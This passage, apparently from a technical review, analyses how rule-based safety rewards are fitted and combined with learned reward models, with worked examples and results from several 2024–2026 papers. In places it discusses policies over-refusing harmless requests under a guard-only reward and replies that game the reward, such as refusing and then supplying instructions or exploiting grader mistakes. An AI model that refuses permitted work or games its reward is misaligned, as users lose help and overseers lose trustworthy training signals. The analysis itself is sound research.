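The right side is known before the fit begins. If the base reward model scores the better response higher by 1 or more, the right side is zero or negative and the rule term doesn't need to add anything. If the base model scores the worse response higher by 0.5, the rule term must favor the better response by at least 1.5. The weights therefore depend on the base model's mistakes, and a developer who replaces that model has to fit them again.

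The same weights apply to every prompt of a response type, so the fit can't correct the base model's errors on individual prompts. It can only assign each trait a fixed reward or penalty. Pairs that already have a lead of more than 1 don't affect the weights, so the remaining pairs determine them. The loss is convex in the weights, which makes the problem easy to solve because an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum.

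### A worked example

Take a request that should be refused, with invented scores and a grader that is certain of every answer. The base reward model prefers the responses in exactly the wrong order. Three features are enough to correct it, with weights of +1.5 on "refuses", −1.4 on "judgmental" and −1.5 on "disallowed":

| Response | Base score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule term | Combined reward |
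|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 1.5 |
| Disallowed content | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Before the fit, all weights are zero, so only the base scores count. The loss is 1 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 for the ideal refusal against the judgmental one, 1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 for the ideal refusal against the disallowed content, and 1 + 2.0 − 1.4 = 1.6 for the judgmental refusal against the disallowed content. The mean is 1.67. After the fit, the better response in each pair leads by 1.0, 2.0 and 1.0 respectively, and the loss is zero.

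Other weights would also bring the loss to zero. For example, a weight of +3 on "refuses" and 0 on "disallowed" produces the same leads, because the two features are exact opposites among these responses. With weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, the fit arrives at +1.5, −1.4 and −1.5, the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of squares.

The choice of weights matters when the policy writes a kind of reply that the data lack. Suppose a reply with a base score of 2.0 apologises, says it can't help and then gives the instructions anyway. Under the weights in the table, it gets 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, which is below the ideal refusal's 2.5 but above the judgmental refusal's 1.5. Under the alternative weights, it gets 5.0, which is above the ideal refusal's 4.0. Adding such mixed replies to the synthetic data fixes this. The class features also help, since such a reply falls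 into the disallowed class.

If the developer switches to a base reward model that gives the judgmental refusal 2.6 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the old weights bring the judgmental refusal's total to 2.7, ahead of the ideal refusal's 2.5. Refitting changes the weight on "judgmental" from −1.4 to −2.6 and restores the totals of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If the new base model had ranked all three responses correctly, with gaps of at least 1 between their scores, the best weights would have been zero.

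### Running the fit

Mu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.05. They ran it for 1,000 steps, by which time the loss had stopped falling. Nearby learning rates made little difference. They chose the largest weight decay that did not raise the error on the test prompts. The test set therefore had a small influence on the fit, but tuning one number on it is unlikely to have improved the results much.

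Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, not counting the preparation. With 13 to 18 propositions per response, grading four responses to each of the 6,751 prompts takes nearly 400,000 grader calls, on top of the calls for generating and filtering. A developer who changes only the base reward model can keep all these grades, but has to score the same responses with the new model and refit the weights.

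Most of the preparation may be unnecessary. Mu and colleagues refitted the weights on smaller samples and found that about 300 prompts per category gave a low ranking error. By "category" they probably mean response type, in which case 900 prompts would be enough and would require about 55,000 grader calls. So few prompts could plausibly be enough for a model with around 20 adjustable weights. A smaller set also makes it practical to write the synthetic responses more carefully, or to have a person read many of them.

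OpenAI released *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) with the paper. It includes sample responses and base scores, so outsiders can fit the weights without access to OpenAI's reward model.

### Checking the ranking before training

Before running any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues test the combined reward on the held-out prompts. They call this test the outer loop and the fitting the inner loop. If the reward ranks responses poorly, the developer can add features or replace the weighted sum with a non-linear model, then fit again.

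Their measure is the ranking error rate, whose percentages for four grader sizes appeared in the previous section. The published percentages and margins of error match small whole numbers of mistakes, which are easier to weigh:

| Grader | Hard refusal (about 1,060 comparisons) | Soft refusal (198) | Compliance (1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 55 | 46 | 343 |
| Small | 9 | 7 | 182 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 | 57 |
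| Large | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Grader size matters for compliance, but for refusals the medium and large graders differ by four mistakes in total, too few to say that one is better.

The error rate counts only comparisons with the ideal response. If the combined reward ranked disallowed content above a judgmental refusal, the hinge loss would rise but the error rate would stay the same. The order of those two responses matters early in training, when the policy may seldom produce an ideal refusal and improves mainly by moving from the worst replies to mediocre ones. Developers should therefore report the error for every pair of ranks. The difference in reward is also worth reporting, because a correct order with a difference of only 0.01 gives the policy almost no training signal.

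### Weights set by hand

A developer could choose the weights directly instead of fitting them. Mu and colleagues tried this with the five class features alone. They gave "ideal" a weight of 1, "minimum acceptable style" ⅓, "unacceptable" and "illogical" −⅓ each, and "disallowed" −1. In one run they used these weights unchanged, and in another they multiplied them all by ten.

In the worked example, the unit weights give totals of 2.0 for the ideal refusal, 1.07 for the judgmental refusal and 1.0 for the disallowed content. The order is right, but the last two are almost tied. The tenfold weights give 11.0, −1.9 and −8.0. The tenfold and fitted weights both have a hinge loss of zero, so only weight decay discourages a rule term that is ten times too strong.

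The results after training come from an appendix table of raw numbers whose header can't be right for every row. According to the main text, adding the rule term to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal by 16 points. The table lists this improvement, from 75.3% to 91.7%, under the share of replies without unsafe content. The two safety columns therefore appear to be swapped in those rows, and also in the rows for hand-set weights, which otherwise contradict the text. The rows for a reward model trained on outdated safety data match the text only with the header as printed. The figures below follow the text. For the fitted weights, the two numbers are so close that either reading leads to the same conclusion.

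| Weights (medium-sized policy) | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal style in hard refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1% |
| Unit | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1% |
| Tenfold | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9% |

Both hand-set versions were safer than the fitted one but refused more harmless requests. F1 combines the first two columns into one score, and swapping their values would not change it. The fitted weights score about one point higher on F1, which is within the margin of error. Fitting the weights therefore moved the policy to a different point on the trade-off between safety and over-refusal without clearly improving the overall balance.

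The settings differ far more in style. The unit weights produced an ideal refusal in only 2.9% of cases, compared with none for a policy trained without safety data. A gap of ⅔ between "ideal" and "minimum acceptable style" was apparently too small to overcome the base reward model's higher scores for longer refusals. The tenfold weights recovered most of the style but led to more over-refusal. Some of the fitted version's advantage may come from its extra features, because the hand-set runs used no individual propositions. Mu and colleagues also did not report a setting between one and ten, where a hand-set rule term might do better.

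*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with choosing weights by hand. A criterion's average effect on the reward is its weight multiplied by the gap between the grader's average score when the criterion is met and its average score when it is not. Suppose the grader gives "judgmental language" an average of 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent, but gives "refers to a policy" 0.6 when it is present and 0.4 when it is absent. With a weight of −1 on each, a judgmental remark lowers the reward by 0.8 on average and a reference to policy lowers it by 0.2, so the first penalty is four times the second even though the developer intended them to be equal.

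Dividing each score by its gap, the obvious correction, magnifies the noise in the criteria that the grader judges least decisively. Fan and colleagues tested this correction on probabilities computed from "yes" and "no" in the same way as Mu and colleagues' features. Even when they used the true labels to measure the gaps, the share of response groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 74.6% to 71.7%. Fitting the weights to rankings raises the weight on a feature with a small gap only as far as doing so improves the order.

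Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights, importance weights supplied with the benchmark, and weights learned with a hinge loss modelled on Mu and colleagues'. Across ten combinations of grader and scoring method, the supplied weights did worse than equal weights in four and the same in two. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine, but the gains were small. With probabilities as features, learning the weights corrected about three more groups out of about 520 for each grader. Their reward has no base term, so the fit had no base model's errors to correct. They warn that learned weights tend to overfit.

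*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, replaces weights assigned by a teacher model, which can overemphasise secondary behaviours, with weights chosen for their agreement with known rankings. To guard against overfitting to the judge's quirks, it averages this agreement over several perturbed versions of the judge's scores, which disfavours weights that work only for one exact set of scores.

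### Reading the fitted weights

A fitted rule term is short enough to read, which can expose mistakes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and fitted linear weights to 89 of them. Language models given the constitution produced the target rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (a tendency to shift an answer towards the user's stated opinion) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Because the criterion had its own weight, the researchers could see the fault and reverse it. Policies trained with a stronger penalty on sycophancy then depended much less on what the user had said they liked.

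Mu and colleagues take their rankings from the rules, so a model's preference for flattery can't influence them in the same way. A weight can still have the wrong sign if the grader consistently scores a proposition incorrectly, or if two features overlap so much that the fit can offset one weight with the other. The worked example shows a milder form of this problem, in which either of two features can produce the same lead. A trait with a small weight may therefore still be important.

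Gaebler and colleagues suggest constraining the signs of the weights so that a desirable trait can never lower the reward and an undesirable one can never raise it. Their results were qualitatively similar with the constraint. For a rule term, the constraint would stop the fit from compensating for a bad grader by inverting its answers. This is probably a good thing, because the apparent correction of the medium-sized grader carried over poorly to refusal style. If the best unconstrained weight on "states inability to comply" is negative for a hard refusal, the developer should repair the grading prompt.

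### Weights from entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, derive weights from the distribution of the scores, without fitting them to comparisons. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule k they computed the entropy of its scores,

H_k = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses that received the score z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if the scores are spread evenly. The weight is then

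w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−H_j / τ)

with τ = 2. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 3 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A larger τ brings the weights closer to equality.

The formula is based on the observation that rules with high entropy were worse at picking the response that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports a correlation that was still strong (−0.89) when a smaller model rated responses on 20 rules. Each correlation covers only 10 or 20 rules, but the results are notably consistent.

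Li and colleagues add a theoretical argument about fitting the weights with a Bradley–Terry loss. The slope of that loss with respect to w_k is a sum over response pairs of rule k's score difference times a factor between −1 and 1. If the rule's scores are unrelated to which response is better, positive and negative terms cancel, the slope stays near zero, and a weight that starts near zero remains there. A formula that gives such rules little weight would then produce roughly the fitted weights without any fitting.

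The argument's weak point is inferring random guessing from high entropy. A rule whose scores are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, but are always 0.1 higher for the better response in a pair, has nearly maximal entropy and perfect accuracy. Conversely, a rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and receives the largest weight, yet it can't affect any ranking. Li and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely from a capable model, and say such scores may reflect a confident judgement that all the responses satisfy the rule.

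The problem does arise for yes-or-no propositions, because their entropy measures how common a trait is rather than how reliably the grader detects it. In the synthetic data for hard refusals, one response in four contains disallowed content, so that proposition has an entropy of about 0.56. If threatening language appeared in one response in a hundred, its entropy would be about 0.06, and the formula would give it 29% more weight than disallowed content.

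Li and colleagues tested their weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark on which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. All the versions below use the same model with one output per rule:

| Weighting | Overall accuracy | Requests that models should decline ("Do Not Answer") | Harmless requests that look unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (ENCORE) | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |
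| Trained gating network | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |

Most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights comes from one group of requests that the model should decline. On harmless requests that look unsafe, where the risk is over-refusal, ENCORE gained two points over equal weights and scored slightly below the gating network, which learns to choose weights for each input. With a second base model, the reported overall accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%. That result needs checking because its five task scores are identical to those of a different run in the extended version, where the reported average is 87.3%.

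The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *MatrixReward* (2026) compared several ways of weighting criteria for open-ended writing and chat, including a different entropy formula based on how often responses beat one another. Policies trained with the entropy weights averaged 61.5 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for preset importance weights. Two methods that also account for how the criteria correlate scored higher, at 62.2 and 63.0. The paper attributes the entropy weights' lower score to sensitivity to judge noise and extreme responses.

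For a rule term added to a learned reward, ENCORE has a more basic limitation. Its weights are all positive and sum to one, so they settle the relative importance of the rules but leave open how strong the whole term should be. The formula also has no place for the base reward. In the worked example, ENCORE would give the same weights whether the base model scored the judgmental refusal at 1.4 or 2.6, although the second score calls for a penalty nearly twice as large. (Li and colleagues list Mu and colleagues' method under uniform weighting, and Gaebler and colleagues describe its weights as hand-set. Both descriptions overlook the fit.)

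## Choosing how to combine the two scores

Mu and colleagues fitted their weights assuming that the rule term is added to the base score. A developer can instead let a broken rule override the base score, multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, or use a different reward for each kind of prompt. All of these methods penalise disallowed content, but they treat tone very differently, and some depend heavily on the scale of the base score.

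### Four formulas on one request

In the formulas below, R is the base score, σ is the logistic function, and s is 1 if the response contains no disallowed content and 0 otherwise.

- Addition: R + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ
- Cap: min(−10, R) if the response has disallowed content, min(−5, R) if it refuses, R otherwise
- Product: s · σ(R)
- Routing: s on harmful prompts, σ(R) on harmless ones

The cap comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which the Qwen team describes a family of safety classifiers. The routing rule simplifies one that Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. OpenAI used a product of safety and helpfulness in its safe-completion training for GPT-5. The table applies each formula to the three responses from the worked example:

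| Response | Base score | Addition | Cap | Product | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 1.0 | 2.5 | −5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.4 | 1.5 | −5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Disallowed content | 2.0 | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

All four formulas rank the disallowed content last, but only addition ranks the ideal refusal first. The cap and the routing rule give both refusals the same score, so training does not favor the polite one. The product, like the base model, scores the judgmental refusal higher.

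This comparison is a little unfair because only the sum includes a feature for judgmental language. If the product's safety score also reflected tone, a score below about 0.91 for the judgmental reply would put the ideal refusal ahead. Routing could use the whole rule term as the reward for harmful prompts, which would give 1.5, 0.1 and −1.5. Correcting tone therefore depends less on the formula than on including a rule about tone in the reward.

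A weakness of addition is that a high base score can make up for a broken rule. If the policy wrote forbidden instructions that the base model scored above 4.0, their total would exceed the ideal refusal's 2.5. The cap as applied here and the product both prevent this, however high the base score. But they also give a reply with one forbidden sentence the same score as a full set of instructions, so the policy gains nothing by cutting the full set down to one sentence.

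The results of the cap and the product also depend on the base model's zero point, which preference training does not set because it fixes only the differences between scores. Mu and colleagues centred their scores before plotting them because base rewards can differ from prompt to prompt. If the base scores for this request were all 12 points lower, at −11, −10.6 and −10, addition would give the same ranking with the same gaps. The caps would have no effect, since every score would already be at or below its cap, and the disallowed content would rank first. It would also rank first under a product without σ, because its score would be 0 and the refusals' scores would be negative. A shift of 12 is extreme, but a developer who uses caps should check that the caps lie well below the base scores on real prompts.

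### How large to make the rule term

A sum avoids the problem of the zero point but needs an exchange rate between the two scores. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, set one by hand. Their rules concern the general quality of answers rather than refusals. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read 256 pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback preference dataset and worked out why the preferred response in each pair was better. It then turned each chain of reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the original number. During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judges whether a response satisfies each rule. The reward, before the KL penalty, is

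R_tot = R_rm + 10 · (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5

Wang and Xiong chose the two constants to bring the rule score to about the same magnitude as the learned reward. The −7.5 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. With the factor of 10, satisfying another tenth of the rules raises the total as much as one more point of base reward.

Wang and Xiong sampled only two responses per prompt, so the factor affects training only when it changes which response has the higher total. GRPO subtracts the mean of the two rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which produces the same pair of opposite values whatever the original gap. Suppose the base model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, but B satisfies 30% more of the rules. B gains only 0.3 without scaling, so A keeps the higher total, but the factor of 10 raises that gain to 3 and puts B ahead. When the base model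 and the rules favor the same answer, the factor doesn't change the ranking.

The method beat all the baselines, which used the same learned reward model:

| Training method | Win rate against the starting model, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Second-turn score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 15.2% | 6.78 |
| GRPO | 75.9% | 15.1% | 7.38 |
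| GRPO, length control | 75.9% | 16.8% | 7.35 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 7.00 |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 7.83 |

The gain is only about one point on UltraFeedback but nearly five on AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. For MT-Bench, Wang and Xiong extracted a separate set of rules from half of the 80 questions and tested on the other half.

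It is less clear that the extracted rules deserve the credit. The grading prompt told the model to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise, so every rule was partly a rule about length. An ablation should separate this instruction from the scaling, but the paper's table and text label the runs differently. The rows below follow the table. (It also swaps the headings of its two AlpacaEval comparisons, which the main results make it possible to correct.)

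| Run | UltraFeedback win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| No scaling, no conciseness instruction | 75.7% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| No conciseness instruction | 74.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% |

According to the text, one run lacked only the scaling and the other lacked both the scaling and the conciseness instruction. If so, the last row is probably the run that lacked only the scaling, and scaling adds about five points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The table's labels seem more plausible, because the raw win rate in the last row is five points above the length-controlled one. That gap suggests long answers, which would be surprising if the grader had been instructed to favor conciseness. If the labels are right, scaling without the conciseness instruction raised one measure by two points and lowered another by one.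 Under either reading, no run without the instruction beat the best baseline on UltraFeedback or on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Much of AutoRule's advantage may therefore come from the conciseness instruction, a single sentence that its designers wrote by hand.

Wang and Xiong also trained AutoRule and the three GRPO baselines for two passes over the data. Win rates on UltraFeedback were similar until step 52, after which plain GRPO and the version with a length penalty declined, while AutoRule and the version with length control did not. The length-control version had a KL coefficient five times as high and a lower learning rate, so it could drift less. But AutoRule used the same settings as plain GRPO, which suggests that the rule score itself slowed the decline. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about five points ahead of the baselines. Each measurement used only 128 examples, which gives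 a standard error of nearly four points, so the general trend is more trustworthy than the gap at any one step.

A larger factor also strengthens any bad rules. One rule that AutoRule extracted from UltraFeedback is that the assistant should address ethical considerations and legal compliance where relevant, whereas Mu and colleagues' rules discourage mentioning either. With AutoRule's rules, the combined score could reward the kind of lecture that GPT-4 gave about cigarettes.

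### Normalising before or after the sum

Another way to put two scores on the same scale is to normalise each before adding them, as Glaese and colleagues did for Sparrow with running averages. *GDPO* (2026) does this within each group of responses, so that different combinations of rewards stay distinguishable. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) also recommend normalising before adding, but for a different reason. When GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation, each term's effective weight is its chosen weight times its own standard deviation, divided by that of the sum. Raising one weight usually increases the standard deviation of the sum and so shrinks the contribution of every other term. Normalising each term first removes this side effect. Girgis and colleagues tested this on a gridworld, driving and mathematics, but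 not on refusals.

Normalising the two scores separately can seriously distort the combined reward if the weights were fitted to raw scores. If the three responses in the worked example form one GRPO group, normalising the sum turns their totals of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Normalising the base score and the rule term separately, then adding them with equal weight, gives 0.06 for the ideal refusal, −0.11 for the judgmental refusal and 0.05 for the disallowed content, so the ideal refusal has almost no lead over the disallowed content. The fit had made the rule term's spread three times that of the base score to overcome the base model's errors, and separate normalisation removed that difference. A developer who wants to normalise separately should fit the weights to the normalised scores.

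Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small weights less small than they look. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, built an additive reward in the style of Mu and colleagues' rules, but without a learned helpfulness model. Their policy can use a tool to look up safety rules before it answers. The reward is

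R = P_h · P_f · (R_s + R_c − P_r)

R_s gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt and 0.5 for a safe answer to a harmless prompt on a sensitive subject. R_c adds 1 point if the policy complies with the harmless prompt, so the maximum is 1.5 for both kinds of prompt. P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty look-up, P_h sets the whole reward to zero if the policy invents rules instead of looking them up, and P_f penalises formatting errors. The reward has no term for tone, so the ideal and judgmental refusals would both get 1.5.

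After imitation training and reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter version gave safe answers to 98.9% of harmful prompts, up from 65.7%, and its over-refusal rate stayed at 6.0%. Qwen3Guard both supplied the reward and judged the results, so the figures could partly reflect replies that exploit its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues wanted the policy to look up rules less often, so in one experiment they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each look-up on a sensitive but harmless prompt. In fewer than 50 steps, the policy stopped looking up rules for these prompts altogether. This is probably because GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are safe and compliant, and four of them looked up rules. Those four get a reward of 1.4 and the others get 1.5. Normalisation turns these rewards into −1 and +1, and would do the same if the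 penalty were ten times as large. A minor style rule could have the same outsized effect once a policy has learned to satisfy the major rules.

### Training without a helpfulness score

Qwen3Guard's safety training provides the clearest test of what a base reward model contributes. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward was the capped formula from the start of this section, with a helpfulness model called WorldPM supplying R. To avoid grading the policy with the classifier that had trained it, the team measured safety with two other models. The results below are for the mode in which Qwen3-4B answers without reasoning first:

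| Reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only reward was 1 for either a refusal or a safe, useful answer, and refusing is the easier way to be safe. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, but the Qwen team doesn't say which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all of them, the guard-only model refused at least 135 benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. If it covers only the benign prompts, the model refused nearly all of them. The rate has no bearing on over-refusal only if it excludes the benign prompts.

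The hybrid both added the helpfulness score and penalised refusals, so the test can't show how much of the fall in refusals came from WorldPM. The higher win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests, is better evidence for the helpfulness score, since a penalty on refusals alone would be unlikely to improve ordinary answers.

The penalty applies to every refusal, however well phrased, and the Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts. A safe reply that avoids refusing, such as general information about the dangers of explosives, keeps its full helpfulness score and ranks above even an ideal refusal. This suits a developer who wants a safe partial answer wherever possible, but it conflicts with a behaviour policy that calls for a hard refusal. It also gives the model no reason to be polite when it does refuse. Rewarding partial answers may explain why the two judges differ by almost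 12 points on the hybrid model, since judges can disagree about whether a partial answer is safe, while a flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe.

Mu and colleagues also trained a policy using only the rule term as the reward on safety-related prompts, including harmless ones near the safety boundary. The base reward model still scored all other prompts. The policy answered 91.3% of harmless requests, compared with 93.7% when it had both scores (assuming the two safety columns of the appendix table are swapped). The share of hard refusals in the ideal style hardly changed, at 74.4% compared with 76.7%. The policy kept answering harmless requests because the rules for those prompts reward compliance and penalise refusals. Either written rules or a learned score can provide this incentive to answer. The published results for this run don't measure answer quality, which removing the base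 score would probably harm most.

### A separate reward for each kind of prompt

Routing applies this separation to the whole dataset. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues call their method TARS, and its full formula is

R = r_f · r_s on harmful prompts, and R = r_f · r_n on harmless ones

The safety score r_s comes from a moderation model that rates the answer from 0 to 1 for harms such as hate and violence. If the highest rating is below 0.1, r_s is 1; otherwise, it is 1 minus that rating. The helpfulness score r_n is a general preference model's score passed through the logistic function. The format score r_f is 1 if the policy's reasoning has the correct markers and 0 if not.

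No prompt receives both rewards, so the developer balances them through the mix of prompts and doesn't have to weight one against the other. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. A higher share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also refused more and reasoned more briefly. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off, the responses got shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too, much as Qwen3-4B did with the guard-only reward. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward preserved the model's reasoning, and adding harmless prompts that sounded harmful reduced refusals further.

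The evidence that the rewards need to be separate is weaker. When Kim and colleagues also used the preference model on harmful prompts, they got nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusals as with routing. Combining the two approaches gave an equivalent trade-off. The main advantage of routing was a wider range of settings, including safer ones for a developer willing to accept more refusals.

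Routing also changes which labelling mistakes are dangerous. With Mu and colleagues' rules, the main risk is marking a harmless request for hard refusal. With TARS, that mistake does little damage, because a refusal and a safe answer both score 1. But if a harmful request is marked as harmless, the response receives only the helpfulness reward. In the worked example, the scores would be 0.73, 0.80 and 0.88, and the forbidden instructions would score highest. A developer can prevent this by keeping a penalty for disallowed content on both routes.

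### Adjusting the weight during training

All the methods so far fix the weights or the prompt mix before training starts. A constrained method instead fixes the result the developer wants, such as a limit on the rate of harmful answers, and lets training find the weight. The best-known version for language models is Safe RLHF. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, it collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The policy then has to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice it trains on

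R − λ · cost

and the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any one moment, this is ordinary addition with a weight of −λ.

In *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), the multiplier λ changes after every step by 0.5 times the measured rate minus the budget, and stays between 0 and 10. If a developer applied this rule to tone, with a budget of 10% judgmental refusals, and the policy was producing 30%, λ would rise by 0.1 per step. In the worked example, λ would have to exceed 0.4 before the ideal refusal scored higher than the judgmental one. With the replacement base model that scored the judgmental refusal at 2.6, λ would have to exceed 1.6, which it could do without a new fit. However, λ would stop rising once the rate fell to 10%, so the method allows some judgmental refusals by design.

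Several successors address weaknesses of Safe RLHF. Limiting the average cost doesn't guarantee how likely the finished model is to meet that limit, so the paper on high-confidence constraints adds a statistical guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds the limit, which is simpler but again requires the developer to choose the size of the penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost while the model generates its answer, without training the policy.

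Han's experiments show how a constrained method can fail when it relies on an automatic grader. The policy was a small vision-language model, and the reward had budgets of 10% for harmful help and 10% for refusals of harmless requests. The grader, an open 4-billion-parameter model, ranked harmful responses well but overstated refusals, reporting an average refusal probability of 0.18 on responses where the true rate was 0.02. This made the refusal budget impossible to meet, so its multiplier kept rising even though the policy hardly ever over-refused. The resulting pressure against refusing worked against the harm budget.

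Han corrected the grader with a calibration map fitted to a few hundred labelled responses. Averaged over three training runs, 4.8% of answers to held-out adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.6% for the uncalibrated budget and 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without a budget. Refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 held-out harmless prompts, but stayed at or below 2% on a set of 400.

GRPO's normalisation caused a second failure. On harmful prompts, Han's base reward was 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of harmful help. The penalty changed this to 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor (1 + λ), so the multiplier λ rose without strengthening the signal. Han restored its effect by skipping this division or by normalising each term separately, as Girgis and colleagues suggest. Adding the penalty to a separately learned base score is less prone to this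 problem, because raising λ changes the balance between two different quantities and can change which response scores highest.

The same experiments suggest that a developer can't copy a weight from one system to another. A fixed λ of 2 left 8.1% harmful answers with Jev, the commercial decision model, as the grader, but 9.7% with the open grader. Reusing the final multiplier from a successful constrained run as a fixed weight also failed. Jev's multiplier peaked at 2.0 and settled at 1.42, but a fixed weight of 1.42 left 12.0% harmful answers, almost the same as with no budget. These comparisons come from single training runs, and the effect of Jev's budget varied considerably between runs.

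Mu and colleagues' fitted sum can work with a less accurate grader, because if the grader overstates every response's score by the same amount, the error cancels when responses are compared. A constrained method compares the average score with a fixed limit, so the same error changes the weight. A developer who wants to limit rates directly would therefore need a gold set large enough to check the grader's probabilities as well as its yes-or-no answers.

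## What training with the combined reward changed

Mu and colleagues compared the fitted sum with two other ways of training a model. All three versions went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO, but they learned about safety from different material:

- The *helpful-only model* saw demonstrations and comparisons of helpfulness, and its prompts contained no unsafe requests.
- The *human-data model* also learned from annotators who had spent several months labelling similar safety prompts. For each prompt they collected four responses, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one. This material made up 3% of the demonstrations. (This is the repaired model, not the earlier one that refused everything.)
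- The *rule-term model* imitated the synthetic ideal responses and then trained on the helpful-only reward plus the rule term, using the same safety prompts as the human-data model.

The researchers trained each version at two sizes, large and medium, out of the four they had used for graders. The reward models and graders were large in both cases. Because results after reinforcement learning vary a lot, the researchers averaged scores over five checkpoints near the end of training. But checkpoints from the same run share that run's random variation, so the published standard errors probably understate how much a second run would differ.

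### The human evaluation

The prompts for the human evaluation came from two public collections. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, from which the researchers took prompts that their moderation model flagged as unsafe. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Members of the research team read each prompt, decided which type of response it should get, and recorded which type each model had given. They didn't see the models' names, and the replies appeared in random order. They judged that the models should comply with 283 prompts and give a hard refusal to 70.

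| Large model | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 | Unsafe replies | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% ± 1.3 | 98.1% ± 0.8 | 95.8% ± 0.8 | 21 | 5 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% ± 2.2 | 91.7% ± 1.3 | 0 | 41 |
| Rule term | 97.3% ± 0.9 | 97.0% ± 1.0 | 97.1% ± 0.7 | 9 | 8 |

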